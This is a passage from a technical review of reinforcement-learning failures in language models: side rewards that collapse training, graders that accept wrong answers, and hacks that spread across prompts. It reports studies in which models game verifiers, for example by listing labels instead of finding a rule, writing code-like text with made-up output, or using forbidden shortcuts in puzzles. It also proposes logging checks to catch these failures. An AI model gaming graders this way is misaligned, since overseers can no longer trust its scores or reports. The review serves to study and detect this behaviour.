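4. The agent explores less and repeats actions whose results it can foresee.
5. It completes fewer tasks, so more groups are all-fail, and the loop tightens.

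All three models ended with perfect predictions, episodes that ran to the 50-step limit, and no completed tasks.

| Model | Highest success rate before collapse | First check with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.8% at step 15 | Step 30 |
| 4B | 34.4% at step 25 | Step 85 |
| 8B | 40.6% at step 20 | Step 65 |

The two larger models improved at first, so someone watching only the early success rate would have had no reason to stop training. Wang had predicted that the largest model would collapse last, but the 4B model outlasted it. Wang then proposed that the timing depends on how quickly a model learns to predict compared with how quickly it learns the task. The idea is plausible, but Wang formed it after seeing the results, and three data points are too few to test it.

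In a 12-episode replay, the collapsed 1.7B model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%, but it also made fewer invalid moves (0.5%, down from 17.3%). A developer who tracked only formatting and valid actions would have thought the model was improving.

Measurements of the all-fail share are evidence for the loop. In a run with groups of eight, the share rose from a little over half to 100% and stayed there, whereas in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. Larger groups didn't prevent the collapse. With the total number of episodes fixed, runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 had their first check with no successes at steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively.

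Reducing the weight didn't help either. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the 4B model finished with success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, as expected from the cancellation.

### Which ingredients the collapse needed

Wang tested the explanation by removing its parts one at a time. The table gives results for the 4B model with one seed, first averaged over the last six checks during training (32 episodes each), then from a separate test on 140 games.

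| Prediction reward | Treatment of the advantages | Last six checks | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Std normalization | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Std normalization | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Mean-only normalization | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Yes | Std normalization, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| No | Mean-only normalization | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing any one of the prediction reward, the division by the standard deviation or the all-fail groups prevented the collapse. This is the strongest causal evidence in the three studies. Most of these runs used a single seed, but three seeds of the ordinary baseline finished between 39.1% and 51.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop to 1%. A second seed with the prediction reward and division by the standard deviation also finished at zero.

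The ranking of the remedies is much less certain. Wang prefers mean-only normalization to dropping all-fail groups because dropping them left success about 10 points below the baseline. In the 140-game test, that gap shrinks to 2 points. Mean-only normalization still beats dropping the groups by 12 points there, but it also beats std normalization by 15 points when there is no prediction reward, so its lead may have little to do with protection from the side reward. Dropping the groups also discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. No run dropped them without a prediction reward, so we can't tell how much the loss of data reduced success.

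The table also shows no sign that the prediction reward helped with mean-only normalization. The reward lowered success by 1 point in the last checks and by 5 points in the longer test, though neither difference is reliable.

Results with other algorithms were consistent with the table. GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also groups individual steps and divides by the group's standard deviation, collapsed to zero. PPO, which uses a value model, finished at 37.5%. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 40.6% with the prediction reward and 44.8% without it. REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch instead of the group, reached 48.4% with the reward and 55.2% without it. These are single-seed runs, so the modest deficits mean little, but collapse occurred only where the trainer divided by the group's standard deviation.

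The failure also occurred in WebShop, the simulated online store. In an easy version with 1,000 products, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and switching to mean-only normalization restored it to 59.4%. In a version with 1.18 million products, success stayed close to the baseline for about 60 steps, then fell to 0.5%.

### Why some rewards did damage without a collapse

Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount. These were still amplified, but the agent could do nothing to increase them. The success rate fell to 23.4% but did not drop permanently to zero. Amplified noise can therefore slow learning badly, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to collect.

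However, that condition isn't sufficient. With a side reward given only for improvements in the prediction score, which the agent could influence, training finished at 28.1% with one seed and 34.4% with another, low but well above zero. With a side reward for correctly recalling earlier observations, it finished at 44.3%, close to the baseline. Wang suggests that a total collapse also requires a useless behavior that earns the maximum side reward without effort, as repeating one action does for prediction, but no experiment has tested this.

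Normalizing the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution at 0.1 also avoided the collapse. But two seeds scored 27.9% and 32.1% in the 140-game test, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for their baselines. The cap limits the size of the prediction reward's advantages, but separate normalization still scales small differences in that reward up to the limit.

Once a model had collapsed, nothing Wang tried brought it back:

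- Another 120 steps of training left the 1.7B model at zero.
- Gradually lowering the weight to zero over the run didn't help the 4B model, which had turned toward collapse while the weight was still about 0.068. Some 30 final steps with almost no prediction reward produced no recovery.
- Switching a collapsed 4B model to mean-only normalization removed the oversized advantages, but all 11 checks over the next 50 steps showed no successes.

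By that stage every attempt in every group fails and nearly every prediction is correct, so neither reward provides a useful training signal. Removing the side reward early did work. A run that reduced its weight to zero during the initial period of improvement finished at 40.1%.

One use of the predictions seemed to help, though not by teaching the model about the household. Wang trained the 4B model to reproduce the correct predictions as ordinary supervised examples, separately from the reward, and success in the 140-game test averaged 59.5% over three seeds, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. Success was higher still when the predictions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the situation (81.4% and 67.9% on two seeds) or replaced with unrelated random words (87.1% on one seed).

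In the supervised version, two of three seeds of the 8B model also fell to zero successes, even though the predictions never entered the reward. Group normalization can't explain those failures, so perfect formatting with no successes doesn't prove that a side reward caused a collapse.

### Length penalties on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues asked whether a much more common side reward, the reward for brevity, should also apply to wrong answers. Developers use it to try to shorten answers, because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer.

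Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 15,000 math problems for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 responses and std normalization. Correct answers earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. Wrong answers had a separate length term with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and the zero-weight version was run with two seeds. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, followed by the average number of tokens. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

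| Step | Weight 0, one seed | Weight 0, other seed | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

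All three runs with a non-zero weight collapsed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that continuous length penalties on wrong answers are the primary cause. They attribute the collapse of the zero-weight seed to a second problem, in which correct answers become too compressed.

Five runs are too few to support that distinction. Four collapsed, and if the term on wrong answers made no difference, the one survivor would still have been one of the two zero-weight runs 40% of the time. The zero-weight run that collapsed also followed almost the same path as the run at 0.01, with lengths within 4% at steps 400, 600 and 800, so there is no sign in those figures that the small penalty had an effect.

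The formula raises a more serious doubt. As printed, a wrong answer loses

weight × (1 − length/limit)

This quantity is largest for a very short answer and zero for one at the length limit, so the formula penalizes wrong answers for being short, which contradicts the paper's text. The formula may be a misprint. But in the four runs that collapsed, answers were generally longer at higher weights, both at step 400 and at the end, as expected if the code used the printed formula. If it did, the all-fail groups were pushing the model toward longer answers, and the cancellation in those groups can't explain why its answers became so short.

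The brevity bonus on correct answers is a more likely cause, since all five runs had it. In an all-pass group, correctness is constant and the weight of 0.3 cancels, so the update favors the shortest answers at full strength. Such groups should be common for a model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500, if the training problems are similarly easy. At a pass rate of 0.95, 44% of groups of 16 are all-pass. All-fail groups are much rarer. Lee and colleagues calculate that they make up only 2.8% of groups even at a pass rate of 0.2. A run that applied the length term only to wrong answers would help settle the matter, but none of the reward formulas they list does this.

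Across all its experiments, the paper counts eight collapses in eight runs with continuous length signals on wrong answers, and one in six among the rest. The sorting behind this apparently much stronger result is questionable. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, a published method that gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It applies length pressure only to correct answers, so its collapse to 55.8% belongs in the other, supposedly safe group. That group also includes training on accuracy alone, which has no length reward that could go wrong.

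Even the surviving zero-weight run did worse than its "stable" label suggests. It scored 10.0% on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), down from 30.0%, and 33.2% on OlympiadBench, down from 55.3%. Its accuracy on MATH-500 had also begun to fall by the last checkpoint, so the run may have ended before it fully collapsed.

### The ACOER remedy

Lee and colleagues propose a replacement called ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Only correct answers earn a brevity bonus, and the bonus has two settings that change during training. The length budget follows the recent average length of correct answers, so it shrinks as they get shorter. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by more than about 2 points.

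After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, cutting length by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. It matched the untrained model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench and solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with the untrained model's 9. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale. Training on accuracy alone also shortened answers by 26%, with no loss of accuracy on MATH-500.

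These figures come from a single run. One of the two runs with a fixed correct-only bonus also finished without collapsing, so one ACOER run that did the same is weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse.

The adjustable weight also cancels in an all-pass group with std normalization, so lowering it from 0.50 to 0.02 leaves the pressure toward short answers unchanged. The moving budget may matter more. The bonus is proportional to log(1 + 5 × (1 − length/budget)), and the budget is normally 85% of the average correct length. For any correct answer more than 2% longer than that average, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The paper doesn't describe how the code handles those answers, which anyone reproducing ACOER would need to know. If the code gives them all the same bonus, many long correct answers would tie, which could relieve much of the pressure to shorten them.

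### Where the three studies agree and differ

| | Prime Intellect | Wang | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded behavior | Using a secret word | Predicting the next observation | Writing shorter answers |
| Normalization | Probably mean-only | Std, with mean-only for comparison | Std |
| Effect of a smaller weight | Not reported | None from 0.1 to 0.01 | Unclear |
| Intended skill | Improved in some runs | Fell to zero | Fell by 23 to 29 points in the runs that collapsed |

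In each study, the model could earn the side reward without getting better at the task, by inserting a word, repeating an action or stopping writing sooner. It already did these things some of the time before training. The main reward did little to counteract the side reward when the model couldn't earn the main reward or was already earning it.

The collapse in Wang's agents required std normalization, but a side reward can spread without it. Prime Intellect's runs are an example, if they used the default settings. Mean-only normalization therefore removes one source of danger but not the simpler one, which is rewarding something the developers don't want.

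The harm to the intended skill also varied. In Prime Intellect's run with the average of all checks, the main reward rose from 0.67 to 0.95 while "silver" spread through the texts. The model learned the task but also picked up an unwanted habit, which isn't reward hacking if the term requires intended performance to stagnate or fall. Wang's agents lost the skill entirely, because they couldn't finish the chores and stay predictable.

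## Flawed graders on hard tasks

In the experiments so far, the side reward was a separate term added to the main reward. A flaw in the main reward can do similar damage. For example, the grader may be a test suite that misses a bug or a model judge that accepts a bad argument. A wrong or cheating rollout that the grader accepts, called a false pass, earns as much as a correct answer. On hard prompts, false passes can make up most of the rewarded rollouts even when the grader is rarely wrong.

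### How difficulty multiplies a small error

Let p be the pass rate and f the false-pass rate, the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer. Assume that it accepts every correct one. A fraction p of all rollouts are then correct and rewarded, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and rewarded, so

share of rewarded rollouts that are false passes = (1 − p)f ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

| Pass rate | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
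|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 91% | 98% |

Half of all passes are false when the model's true solve rate is about equal to the grader's false-pass rate, and all of them are false when the problem has no correct solution. A grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers is therefore very good for a problem that the model solves half the time, but nearly useless for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts.

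False passes also affect groups much more when the task is hard. At a pass rate of 0.001 and with a perfect grader, only 0.8% of groups of 8 contain a pass. With a false-pass rate of 1%, 8.5% of groups contain a pass, and in about 91% of those groups every pass is false. At a pass rate of 0.5 with the same flawed grader, about 3 in 10,000 groups contain passes that are all false.

On such a hard prompt, the group usually contains just one false pass. With std normalization, that pass gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of 8. Mean-only normalization offers little protection, because a false pass earns the full main reward, not a small bonus.

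The prompt also looks easier than it is. Its measured pass rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, so a filter that selects prompts by difficulty can misclassify it.

The table uses a fixed false-pass rate. In practice, the rate may differ between easy and hard prompts, and it changes during training if the model learns what the grader accepts.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Even if 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers, training doesn't have to make the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with only two kinds of answer, good and bad, and a noisy grader. The direction of learning depends on a single number:

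J = probability of accepting a correct answer − probability of accepting a wrong one

If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In the example above J is 0.99, so the model should still learn. The grader rejects 99% of the wrong answers, and the update makes those less likely. If the grader's errors are random, no particular wrong answer keeps being rewarded for long.

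Random errors still slow learning on hard prompts. In the paper's formula, the speed of learning is proportional to J × p²(1 − p)² ÷ s, where p is the pass rate and s is the standard deviation of the measured rewards. A 1% false-pass rate slows learning by about 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, but by about 70% at 0.001. Even with a perfect grader, learning is about 4,000 times slower at a pass rate of 0.001 than at 0.5.

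Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose the 1% of wrong answers that the grader accepts are always the same ones, such as programs with a bug that the tests never trigger. Each then earns full reward every time, just like a correct answer, and J no longer describes the choice the model faces. If training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, the accepted answers keep their original proportions. The model ends up with a perfect measured score, but 91% of its answers are false passes.

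In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be checked exactly, and added errors to the check.

| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
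| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

When the grader accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. The two keywords had different effects because the model learned different habits with them. It could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but with "python" it wrote code-like text and made up the output instead of doing the working that led to correct answers.

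The grader's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another comparison, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, despite the higher error rate.

### The case for tolerating noise

The most encouraging results come from code generation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and corrupted the test results at set rates. Average scores stayed within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a larger loss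 is possible.

The way the noise was added explains much of this tolerance. In the main experiment, an error reversed every test result for a whole group at once, with a fresh random draw each time a prompt came up. Reversing all the rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a noise rate of q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the clean one. At q = 20%, the average training signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction.

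On hard prompts, this design can't produce the dangerous case of a lone false pass being reinforced. If all 8 rollouts fail every test, reversing the whole group turns them into 8 passes, so the group is still uniform and its advantages are still zero.

Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing the results of individual rollouts. At a rate of 10%, this would put at least one false pass in 57% of all-fail groups of 8. Final scores were lower with this noise (0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group noise and 0.884 for clean training), but this setting had only two runs. They acknowledge that none of their controlled experiments models a grader with persistent blind spots.

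They came closer to one by replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The final score was 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.652 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, whose rewards kept rising while the true score fell. These were single runs and the judges differed in several ways, but the second result looks much more like Egashira and colleagues' repeated errors than like random noise.

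### When a wrong answer spreads between prompts

So far, we have considered each prompt's correct and wrong answers separately. But all prompts share the same model weights, so rewarding an answer on one prompt can make it more likely on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines when shared weights spread a false pass and when they suppress one.

They start from a case in which nothing spreads. If training reaches the exact optimum of the reward minus a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward on a prompt keep their original odds. Training then acts as a filter, and the model inherits its mix of correct and wrong accepted answers. Ordinary training takes small steps on shared weights, and the following happens to a wrong answer that the grader accepts on some prompts but not on others:

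1. Let V be the measured pass rate, assumed to be the same on every prompt. Where the grader accepts the wrong answer, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the grader rejects it, its advantage is −V.
2. Each of these updates affects the answer's probability on the other prompts too. The effect is larger where the model gives the answer often, and where the updates for the two prompts change the weights in similar ways.
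3. Let u be the weighted acceptance: the share of this total influence that comes from prompts where the grader accepts the answer. The net push is then proportional to u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V, which simplifies to u − V.

The update therefore makes the wrong answer more common when its weighted acceptance, u, exceeds the measured pass rate. If u is 0.3, the net push is +0.2 at a measured pass rate of 0.1, but −0.3 at a measured pass rate of 0.6, which makes the answer rarer. Std normalization divides both advantages by the same positive number here, so it doesn't change the sign.

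This is why low pass rates should favor hacks that work widely. When most rollouts fail, a failed attempt at the hack is penalized only slightly, while a success earns a large advantage. To displace the correct answer on a given prompt, the hack must also grow faster than that answer does. The formula includes a term for the correct answer's growth, but that term is proportional to the answer's probability, so it almost vanishes on prompts that the model rarely solves. The threshold rises with the measured pass rate, so a hack that spread early in training may become less common later. A hack that works on every prompt has u = 1, so under the formula its probability never falls.

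The formula covers only one of the ways that prompts affect each other, and the remaining effects were about as large. Its sign matched that of the other prompts' exact effect in 93% of 28 averages, but in only 70% of 672 individual cases. Li and colleagues also did not vary the pass rate to test the threshold, so the link between hard prompts and widely usable hacks is derived from the algebra and has not been tested directly.

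### The multiplication experiment

The runs differed in how many prompts shared a false pass. The task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. The model was tiny, with about 100,000 parameters, and could give only 100 possible answers, so every probability could be calculated exactly. In every run, the grader accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong answers on each prompt. In some runs that wrong answer was different on every prompt, and in others it was the same on groups of prompts or on all 64.

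The outcome measure was the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It started at 0.128. After training, it fell to 0.025 (97.4% true accuracy) when the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, but rose to 0.160 (84.0% true accuracy) when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt.

The drop to 0.025 is clear. The rise to 0.160 is not clear, because the ten runs behind that average ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value. How far the hack spread depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction.

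| Training method | Learning rate | Accepted on one prompt | Accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

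In every row, the widely accepted answer did better than the narrow one, but whether it became more or less likely depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, GRPO amplified the universal hack far more than the exact gradient did. The GRPO runs used both random sampling and std normalization, so the table can't show which caused the difference.

When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts on which the wrong answer worked made almost no difference, which confirmed that shared weights were the cause. A KL penalty pulled the model back toward its original mix of answers, but it also undid the helpful suppression of narrow hacks. In that setting, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

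They also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One repair removed a single answer that passed on every prompt, and the other removed an equal number of false passes that each worked on only one prompt. Accuracy was higher after the first repair than after the second, by 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, and the grader's own scores stayed above 97% in all these runs, so neither the error count nor the training reward would have shown which repair was better.

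### Do trained models cheat more on hard tasks?

Tests of finished models show more cheating on harder tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule that explains a set of labeled examples. A weak grader checks only that the answer gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the labels instead of finding a rule. To detect this, they renamed the objects and checked the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

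Together, the models produced 40 such shortcuts at difficulty levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. The shortcuts came from the GPT-5 family and Olmo3, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and none came from the models classed as trained without it. Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort: GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

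These counts of shortcuts can rise with difficulty even if the model's tendency to cheat stays the same. False passes make up (1 − p)f of all rollouts, where p is the honest pass rate and f is the fraction of the remaining rollouts that pass falsely. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, false passes increase ninefold with no change in f, because there are nine times as many failures that could become shortcuts. The observed increase is about elevenfold. Reporting shortcuts as a share of the tasks that a model failed to solve honestly would distinguish a greater tendency to cheat from more opportunities to do so.

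In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied task difficulty directly. They put forbidden shortcuts into text games, along with code that detects their use, and ran five models at five difficulty levels of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero.

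Each combination of model, game and level has only ten runs, so a single rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any single rate. A longer puzzle may also give a model more chances to come across a shortcut. Wordle helps check this because its harder levels allow fewer guesses.

This is good evidence that difficulty makes models that can already cheat more likely to do so. Neither comparison changed the difficulty of the training tasks, so we can't conclude that training on hard tasks caused the models to develop the habit.

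### What happens during training on hard prompts

Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment, but varied the grader. They trained two copies of the same base model, one with the weak check and one with the strict check, which renames the objects. A gap between the weak and strict scores opened partway through training and kept growing in the copy trained with the weak check, but stayed near zero in the other. The flawed grader therefore caused the shortcuts in that run. It is unknown whether easier tasks would have prevented them.

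Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) studied hard prompts in *VeriGate*. They compared the correctness of final answers with scores from a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench and worst on the harder DAPO-MATH-17k, where many correct solutions got low scores. This kind of grader is thus least reliable where a correctness reward is most often zero. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH prompts and 82.9% of DAPO-MATH prompts.

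They then trained on the process score alone and tracked prompts that had still earned no correctness reward after an initial round of ordinary GRPO. The process score rose quickly while correctness stayed almost flat. This doesn't prove hacking, because correctness also stayed near zero on these prompts under the other methods. A second process reward model provides better evidence, giving the trained model's answers an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the one used in training. The gains were therefore largely specific to one grader.

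The damage also extended to ordinary problems, at least for the smaller model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% on MATH-500 after training on the process score, compared with 39.8% after training on correctness. A 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same either way (61.0% and 61.7%). Agrawal and colleagues report no matching run on easy prompts, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of difficulty either.

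The planted-keyword study varied the difficulty of the main reward during training, but its hidden bonus was a separate reward term, not a mistake in judging correctness. The missing experiment would train the same model with the same flawed grader on easy and hard prompts, and repeat the runs enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

### Are hacks inherited or amplified?

The strongest evidence against amplification comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a stricter set of about 105 per problem. Each test set was used in five runs of 400 steps, with groups of 8.

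False passes were common under the original tests. In about 12% of groups with any pass, every pass was false, as was the case in about 14% of such groups in two other model families. These figures are somewhat too high because they count every program that failed the stricter tests as wrong. Zhang audited the 2,821 false passes in the main runs and confirmed only 48% as wrong programs. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests.

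Yet the weak tests did little measurable harm. On problems outside the training set, the model trained with them scored 0.20 points lower, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false passes among rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in a follow-up with the two other families. The untrained models already made most of these kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and didn't teach the model to exploit the tests.

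Zhang also found that false passes correlated with the leakiness of a problem's tests, not with the problem's difficulty. Leakiness is the share of the untrained model's accepted programs that fail the stricter tests. This is the false-pass share in the formula at the start of this section, so it already depends on the pass rate. The regression therefore shows that difficulty helps little in predicting false passes once this share is known, but it doesn't show that difficulty is harmless.

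These results needn't conflict with the runs in which hacking grew. Most of Zhang's false passes were bugs specific to one problem, and in the most common case, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues' keywords and Helff and colleagues' trick of listing the labels worked on every prompt. Zhang's figures also imply a measured pass rate of roughly 60%, so under Li and colleagues' formula a wrong answer would need a weighted acceptance above about 0.6 to spread. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Egashira and colleagues saw plateaus and collapse in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

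Li and colleagues offer this reconciliation only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured weighted acceptance in a full-sized language model. It also only partly fits Zhang's results. The formula predicts that narrow false passes should become rarer, but their share fell in only one of the three model families and stayed flat in the other two.

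## What to log to catch the problem early

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which side reward or grader flaw the model will exploit, and the total reward rises whether or not the model is learning the task. The six checks below, ordered roughly from least work to most, help show where the rise comes from.

Catching the problem early usually requires a record of every rollout. Verma recommends saving the full text, the total reward, each reward component, whether the answer was correct, any parsing failure or cut-off, and the version of the reward code. Saving each rollout's group and advantage also helps. If storage is limited, it is better to save some groups whole than to save parts of every group, because recomputing an advantage requires the whole group.

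### 1. Count uniform groups by the main reward

It helps to log the shares of all-fail and all-pass groups separately, because they need opposite remedies. Some software merges them. For example, verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), which documents a tool for training diffusion models, describes a single figure for groups with no spread in reward, and suggests that a value persistently above 0.5 indicates saturation or badly chosen difficulty. The rise from 54% to 62% in *EP-GRPO* is ambiguous because that figure also combines the two shares.

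The count of groups with no spread in reward needs to use the main reward alone. A length bonus gives almost every group some spread in total reward, so a count based on the total can be zero even when every rollout fails.

The next step is to split both lines by difficulty band, using pass rates measured before training. If the bands are recomputed from the latest results, all-fail prompts land in the hardest band by definition and the split is uninformative.

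Bay and Yearick have released code that calculates the expected share of uniform groups from pass rates, which can be compared with the observed share. The calculation should use each prompt's own pass rate, estimated from a separate sample. More uniform groups than expected means that pass rates have moved or that the rollouts have become too alike.

A fixed alarm level for the number of rollouts in groups with some spread is risky. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two seeds of one configuration both more than doubled their accuracy, but this number fell from 184 to 144 out of 256 in one seed and rose from 112 to 168 in the other. These are single batches, possibly of only 32 groups, so some of the difference is noise, and averages over many batches are safer.

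### 2. Measure how much spread each component supplies

A batch average shows how much of a reward the model collects, but the update depends on differences within groups. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO's advantages are biased toward whichever reward function varies most. For each group, log the variance of every weighted component and its covariance with the total. The covariances add up exactly:

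variance of total = covariance(main, total) + covariance(w × side, total)

Dividing the last term by the variance of the total gives the side reward's share. In the earlier example of four answers with a brevity bonus of weight 0.01, the share is 100% when all four are wrong. When the longest is correct, the share is −0.4%, which is negative because the bonus slightly offsets the reward for correctness.

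How to combine groups depends on the normalization. Std normalization gives every group with any spread the same total squared advantage, so averaging the groups' shares is correct. For those two groups, the average is about 50%. Summing the covariances before dividing would give −0.4%, because the mixed group's variance is tens of thousands of times larger, and the log would not show the problem. Under mean-only normalization, summing first is correct because groups with little spread contribute little.

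The monitor should compute the share from the same set of values that the training code normalizes. If the code normalizes over all the steps in a group, as in Wang's agents, a share computed from episode totals will be wrong. Wang proposed this kind of monitor but didn't run it, so its value as an alarm is untested.

### 3. Recompute the advantages without one component

Remove one component, recompute the group's mean and standard deviation, and compare the new advantages with the old. This needs no new rollouts. There are three outcomes to count:

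- The sign stays the same.
- The sign reverses. In the earlier group with correct answers of 100, 100 and 900 tokens and a wrong one of 500, the 900-token answer goes from −0.42 to +0.58 when the brevity bonus is removed.
- The advantage drops to zero, because the removed component supplied all of the spread.

Counting only sign reversals would miss uniform groups with one side reward, where removing that reward makes every advantage zero. With two side rewards, removing the first lets standard-deviation normalization amplify the second, which may reverse signs. Recomputing the advantages without each component in turn, and then without all the side rewards, covers both cases.

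It is also worth counting correct rollouts with negative advantages. Yan and colleagues showed that side rewards can cause these even in mixed groups.

### 4. Compare the training reward with an independent grader

A useful plot shows the total training reward beside scores on held-out prompts, with those scores coming from a grader that training doesn't use.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to name the facts that decided whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. A program can identify those facts, so the model's answers can be scored exactly. One training reward checked only that the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize naming extra ones. That reward ended at 0.940 on held-out cases, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score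 instead raised it to 0.871, averaged over two seeds.

Another of their rewards checked only whether the model stated the right decision. It reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps then gave no learning signal. The all-pass line from the first check would show that learning had stopped, while a plot of total reward would look like success.

Testing on new prompts won't catch the problem if the same grader scores the responses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the grader's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern after only 320 sampled responses per run.

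For tasks without an exact check, the second grader can be a panel of stronger models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of newly credited criteria that such a panel rejects. With the better of two training graders, that share was 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. Some disagreement is therefore normal, so the warning sign is a rise in the share rejected.

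The held-out set also has to be large enough. With 32 prompts, the standard error can reach 8.8 percentage points, which would hide a substantial decline, but with 500 prompts it is at most 2.2 points.

### 5. Track how the wrong answers change

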